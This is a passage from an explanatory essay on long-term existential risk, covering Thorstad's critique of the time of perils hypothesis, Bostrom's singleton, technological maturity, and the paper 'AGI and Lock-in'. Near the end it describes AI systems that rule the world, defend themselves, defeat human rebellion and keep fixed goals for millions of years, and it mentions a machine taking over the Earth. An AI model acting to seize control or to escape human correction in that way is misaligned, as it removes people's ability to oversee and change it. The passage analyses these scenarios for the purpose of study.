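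Thorstad also objects that safety measures can be dangerous themselves. More labour with present technology could not stop a large asteroid, so protection would require research into deflecting asteroids. But technology that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it, and Ord is among those who think developing it would be a bad idea. This worry also applies to the newer model. If many defensive technologies are dangerous, sacrifices for safety produce less of it and β is smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer some evidence that safety spending has diminishing returns, but they assume that β exceeds α, and note that catastrophe would otherwise be unavoidable. Aschenbrenner acknowledged a similar limit in 2020, writing that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing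 returns.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes a planner who balances consumption against safety. Real governments share the benefits of safety with the rest of the world, so each would prefer to leave the spending to others, and short election cycles give politicians little reason to spend on the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy, but it requires only that governments strike this balance eventually, even if they are failing to do so now.

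Rivalry between states is harder still to fit into the model. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the argument, one commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. The model's planner gives up consumption for safety because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. A government that expects a rival to overtake it is weighing the danger of conquest against the danger of the technology, and wealth affects that choice much less. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 version with input from Trammell, concludes that the paper should not change readers' views much.

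### Wisdom and space settlement

Sagan and Ord put more weight on wisdom than on wealth. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow up, and hopes that humanity will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why wisdom should increase dramatically or how it would reduce risk by so much.

Thorstad takes unity as an example. If a country contains at least 5% of the world's people, a government there that came to care about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. He infers that unity could make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to that government, which is far too little. This calculation leaves out the dangers that rivalry creates, since a united world would have no arms races between great powers. But Ord himself estimates that ruling out great-power war would remove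 perhaps a tenth of this century's risk, and the time of perils hypothesis requires risk to fall roughly a thousandfold.

To act more patiently, governments can appoint commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and some have. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could persuade largely impatient voters to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, and expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

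Sagan also thought that every surviving civilization would have to settle space, because a single disaster can destroy a species that lives on one planet. Thorstad grants that settlements would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates that natural risk is a tiny part of the total, and that even climate change contributes a risk of only about one in a thousand. A machine that had taken over the Earth, or a group able to kill everyone on it with a pathogen, could probably reach Mars as well.

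Settlements around other stars would be harder for a spreading catastrophe to reach. If nothing can travel faster than light, people light years away might have years to prepare for it. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away, and that at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving even two millennia. Distant settlements might therefore help keep risk low in the far future, but something else would have to reduce it first.

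Thorstad leaves aside the further argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every risk.

### Whether a small chance is enough

Some critics reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to matter. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that risk will drop to one in 100 million per century after two centuries at 20%. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16,000 centuries of human life, nearly all of it from that 1% chance. In an online exchange, Thorstad agrees that, on many assumptions, even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis makes reducing risk astronomically valuable. But he says an objection doesn't have to defeat the case for reducing risk on its own, and can still matter by "shedding zeroes" from the estimate.

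Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that the future could be immensely valuable even if existential risk never gets close to zero, because very advanced technology might create a huge amount of welfare in a short time, before a catastrophe occurs.

Both replies may well show that reducing risk is valuable, but neither makes humanity more likely to become secure. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a one in a million chance may have an excellent reason to work to prevent catastrophe, but she should still expect a catastrophe to happen.

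## Bostrom's singleton: security through a single highest authority

Rival governments may build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they become, and each would prefer to let the others pay for global safety. Neither problem would arise if the world had only one government, or something else that did the same job. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton", the set-theory term for a set with one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

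This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power, because it cannot levy taxes and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself.

### What counts as a singleton

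A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, would also be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes two cases that need no central office. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept much the same values, and the cultures and their shared values together make up the agency. In the other, a single moral code spreads until everyone follows it.

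Such a code could enforce itself if it required followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose that each follower loses 2 units a year by following the code and gains 10 units a year if everyone else follows it, or proportionately less if fewer do. A person is then better off joining once more than a fifth of the population has joined, provided that followers can detect cheats, and from that point the code can spread to everyone else through self-interest. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough for world society to pursue goals in a coordinated way, so a code that only forbade theft would not create a singleton.

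According to the EA Forum entry on singletons, humanity only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. The people and groups inside it can still pursue conflicting goals, as they do in a liberal democracy, and their elected representatives could make its decisions. A singleton run by a machine might enforce only a few background rules, so that people hardly noticed it in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy.

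A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach of the Earth. A world republic, for example, would stop being a singleton if a colony on Mars became independent. The government would face the same problems with these outside powers that states now face with each other, including arms races. Several singletons could exist in the same universe, but only if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

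### The problems a singleton could solve

Bostrom thinks all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each party has a reason not to. He lists four such problems that may be especially important for humanity's future.

Arms races are the most familiar problem that a singleton could solve. Two nuclear powers might both be better off without their bombs, but each fears that the other would cheat. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. A singleton would have no rival to arm against, so there would be no risk of a war between states causing extinction. But Ord estimates that great-power war accounts for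 only about a tenth of this century's existential risk, so a singleton would also have to control dangerous technology. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom points out that a ban on some line of research may fail if a single country defects, and that some future dangers may require governments to monitor every significant group or individual. A singleton could apply such bans and monitoring in every country.

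Space settlement could produce a different sort of race. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up the resources of the cosmos trying to get ahead of each other. This need not cause extinction, but humanity could lose much of what those resources might have supported. A singleton could allocate territory in advance so that nobody would gain by arriving first, but it would have to enforce the allocation on settlers who might be light years away.

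A singleton could also prevent one state, elite or individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. The existential risk is an unrecoverable dystopia. This is an odd argument for a singleton, because the group that took the lead might well form one itself, as Bostrom acknowledges. He argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. So the argument supports founding a good singleton early, while people can still influence what it is like, but it doesn't support singletons in general.

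The last problem is evolution, because competition favours whatever spreads fastest, and this may not be anything we value. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom imagines a society of great wealth and technical brilliance with no conscious beings to benefit from it. A state that tried to protect less competitive ways of life might fall behind states that didn't. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing harmful ones and subsidizing those worth keeping, without worrying that a competitor would overtake it.

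The first of these problems is mainly about extinction, but in the other three, civilization survives and permanently loses much of its value. Bostrom argues that such a loss could begin if humanity reaches the height of its technological powers while still divided. It might then splinter into competing factions that nobody could ever reunite, and so miss what might have been its last and best chance to form a singleton. He doubts the factions would fight forever, since a treaty or conquest would probably end the wars. Wasteful competition over resources seems harder to end, because it can continue in peacetime.

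### All the eggs in one basket

The main danger Bostrom sees is that a singleton turns out bad. States can go bad too, but Bostrom warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a world of many states, a state that ruins its economy falls behind the others, which may also intervene or invade. Some of its people emigrate, foreign science and technology gradually reach those who stay, and more successful societies give reformers an example to follow. None of this can happen under a singleton, because there are no outside societies.

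These correctives matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose a good regime has a 5% chance of turning bad in any century. If a bad regime has an even chance of recovering in each later century, society will be under a bad regime about 9% of the time in the long run. If recovery is impossible, the regime is more likely than not to have turned bad after 14 centuries, and eventually it is certain to. This comparison is a little unfair to singletons, because in a divided world a bad regime can also conquer or corrupt its neighbours.

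The power to prevent internal threats may make recovery less likely, since rulers can easily treat a reform movement as a threat. A democratic singleton could avoid part of this problem, because voters could change its leaders and policies while the world republic itself remained permanent, just as states today survive elections. However, someone would have to decide which changes counted as reform and which as an attack on the republic, and there would be no outside power to appeal to.

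Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself. These could set examples for one another and take in one another's emigrants, but only as long as the central authority allowed it. In the discussion beneath an online reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 8*, one participant proposed a similar arrangement, in which a single machine would contain several systems with slightly different goals that kept each other in check. Another replied that this would be fragile, because each system would have an incentive to take computing time from the others.

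Forming a singleton could be dangerous too, especially if one country tried to do it by force while others were still well armed. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent one could also be risky in some situations. Without adequate safeguards, a system that could monitor everyone on Earth would create what Bostrom calls "very significant existential risks", since a repressive regime might use it to stay in power and stop all further progress.

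### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how capable a singleton would have to be to last. He calls a singleton "wise" if it is patient and understands existential risk well enough to take proper care over the very long term. As *Superintelligence 8* summarizes his definition, a set of capabilities exceeds the wise-singleton sustainability threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe.

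Below a certain threshold, for example if its population is too small, a species soon dies out. Between that threshold and a higher one, the sustainability threshold, survival depends on luck, though the two may be quite close together for a wise singleton. Once a wise singleton passes the sustainability threshold, Bostrom thinks it will almost certainly keep gaining capability until it reaches an extremely high level. Such a civilization therefore tends to end up either extinct or enormously powerful.

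Bostrom argues that the threshold is low enough that humanity has already passed it. A wise singleton with our technology could delay synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence while it improved education, information technology and collective decision-making. It could then use these improvements to review its options thoroughly before taking any dangerous step. He even suggests that humans may have passed the threshold in the Stone Age, although a singleton was not realistically possible then, because with axes and fire 20,000 years ago they perhaps already had an excellent chance of surviving to the present.

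The argument depends on natural risks being small enough for the singleton to take its time. If they are 0.01% a century, it could wait 10,000 years and face a total risk of about 1%. Bostrom says elsewhere that even a delay of several million years would be brief compared with the time needed to settle the universe. But at the same level of natural risk, a civilization that waited three million years would have only about a 5% chance of surviving the wait. A very patient singleton would therefore need to protect itself against natural hazards early, even while it postponed other technology.

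The threshold shows that a lack of technology isn't what makes humanity insecure. It doesn't show that a singleton would be secure, because that depends mainly on the assumption that the singleton is wise. An unwise singleton with the same capabilities might rush into every danger that a wise one would postpone. A wise singleton would also have to stay wise. With a 1% chance per century of losing its patience, it would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for 10,000 years. Postponing biology for that long would also mean preventing every ambitious researcher from working on it in secret, so assuming that a singleton is well coordinated means assuming a great deal.

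### Why supremacy is not enough

Suppose existential risk is 1% a century and rivalry between states causes half of it. A singleton that ended the rivalry and changed nothing else would raise the average wait for an existential catastrophe from 10,000 years to 20,000. To be secure in Ord's sense, it would also have to reduce the other risks and keep them low.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent "any threats" to its existence. This makes more sense as a claim about rivals and rebels, because if it included physical threats, probably nothing would ever qualify as a singleton. Bostrom accepts, for example, that a change in the state of the vacuum, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, might destroy us at any moment. On the narrower reading, a singleton could be completely safe from overthrow and still be destroyed by an accident at one of its own laboratories.

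A singleton's mistakes would be especially dangerous because they would apply everywhere. When countries choose their own policies, some may avoid an error that the rest make. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on one, they might choose a future that looked best but turned out to be dismally flawed. A singleton with advanced technology would be in nearly the same position. It would have solved the problem of getting people to act together, but it could still choose the wrong goal.

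A singleton might also be unwilling to spend enough on safety. It would have no other countries to leave the cost to, but Bostrom points out that most of the people who benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe haven't been born yet. Even a world state would therefore capture only a small fraction of the value for its own citizens, and it would still be tempted to leave the cost to later generations. Ord's risk budget requires each generation to resist that temptation, and a single authority could exceed the budget as easily as multiple authorities could.

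Central control also conflicts with the protection that comes from spreading out. Sandberg and Armstrong's calculations about backup settlements assume that the settlements fail independently. A single bad order can destroy all the settlements that obey one authority, but settlements free to disobey may become rivals and end the singleton. Distance makes central control harder, because a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Bostrom's solution in *Superintelligence* is to send out machines that copy their values so accurately that they never need new orders, but those machines would also copy any error in the values.

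Bostrom says that a singleton can be good, bad or neutral, so even a permanent global tyranny would meet his definition.

### Whether a singleton will form

The *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton is the historical trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and global institutions. He also expects some future technologies to help a singleton form, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence. A group with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could use it to stop anyone else from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow as global problems became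 more obvious, particularly after a disaster, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war.

The historical trend toward larger political units is weaker evidence that a singleton will form than it looks. Since 1945 the membership of the United Nations has grown from 51 states to 193, mainly because empires and federations broke up. Smaller groups have also often united to defend themselves against a common enemy, and unless it met aliens, a world about to unite completely would have no such enemy.

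The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, raises a different objection to the argument from a decisive lead. He criticizes Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis notes that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, the first group to build a very intelligent machine might not be able to dominate the rest, which would leave other routes to a singleton, such as a treaty or a shared moral code. Even a group with a real lead might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world, although Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that conquest would be far more tempting if a larger lead made it easy and bloodless.

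Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that a singleton will form. Cryptography may make it harder to form one that relies on strong central control, and people who think the dangers outweigh the benefits may successfully resist one. In *Superintelligence* he adds that negotiations can fail even when every party would gain from a deal, because each holds out for a larger share. The result might be an endless conflict in which no singleton forms.

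Bostrom's hypothesis is that a singleton will form "eventually", and the lack of a deadline makes this more likely to come true. He thinks a singleton might be permanently stable once formed. If there were a 1% chance of one forming in each century, and no other outcome were permanent, a singleton would be practically certain within 1,000 centuries. But extinction is permanent too, and so perhaps is the splintering that Bostrom fears. If each of these also had a 1% chance per century, the chance that a singleton came first would be only about one in three. Anyone who thinks the hypothesis is probably true must therefore expect a singleton to form before either extinction or splintering occurs.

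## Technological maturity and the completion conjecture

Even if a world government kept perfect peace, an accident with a new invention could still destroy civilization. Ord suggested that technology may reach a ceiling, which may limit the number of new man-made dangers. This ceiling is central to Bostrom's account of humanity's prospects, and he thinks a civilization that reached it in good condition would have little left to fear.

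### Capabilities close to the maximum

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". The maximum is what a civilization could reach with plenty of time and no catastrophe. He expects a mature civilization to be able to settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run emulations of whole human brains or artificial minds far more intelligent than any person.

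For a civilization to count as mature, Bostrom requires only that it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly if it decided to. It doesn't need to have built or used them. A society of superintelligent machines that had never launched a probe would qualify if it could launch one soon after choosing to.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what life would be like if humanity reached technological maturity and all went well. The book's definition of maturity, as quoted in a Goodreads review, includes control over nature but not productivity. Human labour would become obsolete, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose would require human effort. Human nature would also become fully malleable. According to *New Book Summary*, he uses the word "autopotency" for the ability to modify oneself and one's internal states.

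The argument that technological maturity would bring safety comes from Bostrom's earlier papers, not from *Deep Utopia*. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview about the book, Bostrom says it "just brackets" the problems of reaching the world it imagines, such as making AI systems do what people want and preventing their use for war or oppression. Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, describes that world's inhabitants as having total peace and permanent control of extremely competent AI.

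There he sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to maturity. Humanity may go extinct before reaching it, or may survive without ever reaching it, which he calls permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in a way that is dismally flawed and can't be fixed. Or it may reach maturity in good condition but permanently lose its prospects later, which he calls subsequent ruination. Maturity matters so much in this scheme because it would let a civilization gather far more resources and use them far more efficiently to create valuable lives.

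### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to expect that humanity will reach technological maturity if it survives. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box that represents all these capabilities. Where people pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

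People eventually develop neglected technologies too, because better instruments and wider understanding make them so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. People may also gain the same capability in another way. For example, Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that, with unlimited time, programmers might write separate software for every intellectual task in the economy and so get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building it.

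He sees two ways the conjecture could be false. The first is that some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. A candidate would be an enormously complex machine that fails if any part is wrong, and that engineers could neither build by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. A long series of hard steps would not be enough, since people could take them one at a time.

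The conjecture would also be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though research in general continued. For example, a permanent worldwide taboo on one branch of biology might leave some of its technologies undeveloped. Over an endless future, somebody would eventually break the taboo if the chance of that happening stayed the same each century, but perhaps nobody ever would if the chance fell as fast as the risk in Ord's schedule. Bostrom expects neglected technologies to become easier to develop as science advances, which would raise the chance, but a society that kept getting better at enforcement could lower it.

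Bostrom allows that someone might find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions. A single exception could matter greatly for security if the missing capability were the only defence against some weapon.

### If research ceases

The conjecture applies only while research continues, and extinction or a permanent collapse would end that research. Bostrom also considers a civilization that repeatedly collapses and recovers. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down all of civilization but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to recur no matter how much the survivors had learned. He thinks this cycle would almost certainly end eventually, in extinction or in a breakthrough to a much higher level of technology, unless the chance of its ending fell towards zero fast enough.

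People might instead decide to stop research, but Bostrom describes several obstacles. Opposition to research would first have to overcome what now looks like an unstoppable process of innovation. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and hold for tens of thousands of years or more. It would also have to be enforced without transforming the human condition. Bostrom doubts that a society under mind control or intensive global surveillance would still count as a continuation of life as we know it.

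This last obstacle doesn't show that research would start again. Bostrom thinks a plateau might last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system with much greater surveillance powers might choose to preserve the status quo.

A civilization that permanently stopped developing technology would keep whatever dangerous technology it already had, and it might never be able to leave the Earth, which the brightening Sun may make uninhabitable in about a billion years. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives until then.

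### What the conjecture leaves open

Even if the conjecture is true and research never stops, we can infer little from it about how good the future will be. That may depend on the order in which people develop technologies, on their laws, cultures and choices, and on luck.

Suppose people can design deadly viruses fifty years before they can make a vaccine against any virus within days. They spend those fifty years in great danger. If the vaccines come first, the viruses are much less of a threat, even though both histories end with the same capabilities. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which stands for an easily made and hugely destructive technology with no effective defence.

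People who have a capability may also choose not to use it. The nuclear powers fought several wars in the decades after 1945 without using nuclear weapons. Protective technologies can go unused too. For example, the ability to deflect asteroids would protect nobody if voters refused to fund its use.

Bostrom avoids calling the growth of technology "progress", because more capability doesn't necessarily make things better. He uses "technology" broadly, to include institutions and procedures such as double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. A technologically mature civilization should therefore know very effective ways of organizing itself, but it might not adopt them.

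### Sustainable trajectories

Environmentalists often call a way of life sustainable if people could keep it up for a long time. Bostrom thinks humanity should instead aim for a sustainable trajectory, which is a course of development with a high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, even if it passes through unstable conditions.

He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket on the launch pad can stay there for a long time before the weather destroys it, and a rocket in space can coast for a very long time, but a rocket in mid-air will soon run out of fuel. If it burned just enough fuel to hover, it could stay in one place for longer but would then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

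This advice is good only if the destination is much safer, an assumption built into the rocket analogy. A civilization that stayed where it was, at a risk of 0.5% per century, would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. If it instead went through five centuries at 3% and then faced only 0.001% per century, its chance would be 85%. But if the risk returned to 0.5% after the five dangerous centuries, its chance would be slightly lower than if it had stayed where it was.

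Bostrom sets four conditions for the state that humanity should try to reach. People should have far greater intelligence, knowledge and judgement, be far better at solving global coordination problems, and have far better technology and far more resources. Their values should also have remained uncorrupted or improved. Technology and coordination would give people more options, insight would help them predict the results of each option, and good values would make them want the better ones.

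He warns that more technology, insight or coordination isn't better at every stage. A civilization might doom itself by acquiring some technology before it has the insight and coordination to handle it, so the shortest route to maturity may not be the safest. Engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but nobody has solved the corresponding problem for humanity.

### Why Bostrom expects little risk after maturity

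Bostrom includes subsequent ruination in his classification "for completeness". He says we need not worry about it in practice, because all we can do now about events after maturity is help humanity reach it in good condition. But we need to know how likely subsequent ruination is to judge whether a mature civilization would be secure. Bostrom thinks it might be unlikely, and perhaps extremely unlikely if humanity gets the initial setup right.

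Bostrom gives several reasons why a technologically mature civilization would be safer. Once there are many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot destroy everyone. Few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. The civilization would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so it would be better at foreseeing dangers, and its technology would let it act against many of them. It would probably also be able to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom suspects that most of the remaining danger would come from outsiders, such as extraterrestrials or beings running our world as a simulation.

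We can test these reasons by splitting the risk per century, *r*, into two parts:

*r* = *d* + *h*,

where *d* is the risk from new discoveries and *h* is the risk from capabilities that people already hold. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out natural hazards. At the ceiling of technology *d* is zero, but *h* may not be.

*h* may be higher at maturity than ever before, because a civilization keeps every dangerous technology it survives discovering. Suppose there are twenty such technologies. Discovering each one carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each then adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk in every later century. A civilization has an 82% chance of surviving all twenty discoveries. It then faces a constant risk of 0.2% per century, so it can expect to last only another 50,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to reduce that risk by a factor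 of nearly 200,000. How hard this would be depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage at the limits of technology.

By Bostrom's definition, a mature civilization may not even have eliminated *d*. A superintelligent civilization counts as mature if it could quickly invent the technologies it lacks, so it may not yet have made many of the dangerous discoveries.

### Whether colonies would help

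Colonies could reduce *h*, but a civilization might not have any when it reached maturity. Bostrom expects it to start with a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that a Mars settlement able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build.

Over longer periods, colonies have a great advantage because a civilization could keep adding them after it had run out of things to invent. Sandberg and Armstrong's calculations suggest that even a very slowly growing number of settlements could keep the total risk finite, as long as they fail independently. But JordanStone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that settling the galaxy would make civilization less secure. Some disasters, such as self-replicating machines or an artificially triggered vacuum collapse,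 might spread from star to star. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent groups would be able to start one, and he thinks one of them almost certainly would eventually, unless extremely effective government prevented it.

Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of perishing in a local disaster, and a one in a million chance of starting a disaster that destroys all of them. With one settlement, a civilization's risk of extinction is about 10% per century. With six, it falls to about seven in a million, since all six are very unlikely to perish in local disasters in the same century. After that, each new settlement makes the civilization less safe, because it raises the risk of a shared disaster by more than it lowers the risk of losing every settlement to local ones. At 100,000 settlements the risk is 9.5% per century, almost as high as with one.

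One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could reduce extinction risk to zero, because no disaster could reach them all. But a disaster that spread at the speed of light would eventually catch a slower probe unless the accelerating expansion of the universe put the probe permanently out of reach. The commenter also conceded that most of the future's value could still be lost, and Ord and Bostrom might well count that as an existential catastrophe even if a few distant colonies survived.

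### Foresight and coordination

Superintelligent foresight is probably the strongest of Bostrom's reasons, because it could reduce risks of every kind, including risks from capabilities already held. He told Clearer Thinking that advanced AI differs from other existential risks because, if it goes well, it could protect humanity against many of the others. But he gives no estimate of how much it would reduce risk, and he notes that foresight doesn't help when no effective action is available. A hostile group might also have superintelligent advisers.

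Bostrom's argument about coordination depends on how he classifies catastrophes. Suppose any civilization that reaches maturity without a singleton declines irreversibly. He would then class that outcome as a flawed arrival at maturity, so any civilization that arrived in good condition must have been able to solve its coordination problems.

This argument makes subsequent ruination less likely partly by reclassifying some failures. Suppose 100 civilizations reach maturity, rivalry inevitably ruins 40 of them, and the other 60 last. None of the 100 suffers subsequent ruination, but a civilization that has just reached maturity and can't tell which group it belongs to has only a 60% chance of lasting. Rivalry might also be dangerous without making decline inevitable. A divided civilization could then reach maturity in good condition, by Bostrom's definition, without having solved any of its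 coordination problems.

Some causes of rivalry would remain at maturity. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom imagined two billionaires who both want the world's largest yacht, which no amount of economic growth can give them both. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom underplays such limits. He argues that people will still want control over one another, that resources will remain finite, and that as soon as one lineage of machines or people reproduces exponentially, everyone else will have to compete with it. A population that doubled every century would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁹ between its first century and its hundredth, while a region expanding at nearly the speed of light would grow in volume only about a millionfold.

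Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that this competition will be hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation. He is only guessing that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, and a singleton could perhaps limit reproduction. But people would have to enforce that limit for as long as the civilization lasted, so they could never solve coordination permanently.

### Whether a civilization could know it had reached the ceiling

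A civilization that wrongly believed it was technologically mature might relax its precautions just before a dangerous discovery. To check whether it was mature, it would have to know what technology could never do. Bostrom describes a method that the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulations and the known laws of physics to study machines that nobody can build yet. This method can show that a capability is possible, but not that every possible capability has been identified.

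Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a very low probability of disaster, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. This would apply even to a mature civilization that had a complete theory of physics and calculated from it that no dangerous discoveries remained. Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion per century, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times what they calculated. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* similarly thought that a civilization that had surrounded at least one star with energy collectors would be practically invulnerable to extinction unless we are badly wrong about physics.

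A long period without discoveries would also be evidence that a civilization has reached the ceiling. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an even chance that nothing is left to discover. If something is left, it treats every chance of a discovery per century, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After 99 centuries without a discovery, it should be about 99% confident that it has reached the ceiling. To reduce its doubt to one in a million, it would have to wait about a million centuries, or 100 million years. It would also have to keep searching throughout, because a lack of discoveries is no evidence if nobody is looking. If there is something left to find, that search might uncover a technology that destroys the civilization.

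## A permanent institution run by artificial general intelligence

The safeguards described so far need somebody to maintain them for as long as the civilization lasts. A singleton has to stay wise, and a technologically mature civilization has to keep control of all its dangerous technologies. But people die, and their successors often want something different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that machines could do this work instead and keep to the same purpose for millions of years.

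They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume roughly human-level ability because people understand it better than superintelligence and it is enough for the argument.

### What the paper claims

Finnveden and colleagues make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed specifications of their values far into the future without losing any information.
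2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that would probably pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for stopping.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

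The institution could have almost any agenda. It might ensure that future generations always decide matters democratically, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, uphold reverence for one religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

The paper is mostly about whether such an institution is feasible, not whether it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would found an institution whose goal they could never change. Or perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, so it would matter less who the founders were. On the other hand, stability might take little effort. The world's values might even stabilize by default if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer died, and anyone could easily give an AI system any goal without making it less effective.

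### Why past regimes fell

No government has come close to lasting a million years, which seems to count against the idea that an institution run by AGI could. Finnveden and colleagues reply that governments have fallen for particular reasons, and that AGI could remove those reasons.

Many states have fallen to outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost World War II, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without fighting. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries.

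When leaders die, their successors bring new ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators who didn't age would soon fall for some other reason, so a permanent institution would have to deal with all the causes of losing power at once. AGI systems would not age, and killing one would achieve little if there were copies elsewhere.

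New technology can change what people value. Agriculture led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would end at technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that already dominated the world might be secure before then, because no invention would plausibly give a powerless faction enough of an advantage to defeat it.

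Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. Machines that shared the institution's goal would do neither, and if they were powerful enough, they could defeat a rebellion by everyone else.

### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves little of what an author thinks. The Bible records too few of its writers' views for us to know what they would have said about moral problems that modern technology raises. AGI would make it possible to store whole minds. If engineers learn to emulate human brains on computers, an institution could keep its founders' minds and consult them. If they can't, an AGI system could discuss the founders' principles with them at length, including how to apply those principles in many unusual cases, and the institution could store that system.

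Over time, cosmic rays and other faults corrupt stored data by flipping individual bits. The remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In an online comment that the paper links to, Finnveden estimates how many copies this would take. He uses a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day and assumes that a computer resets the copies once a day.

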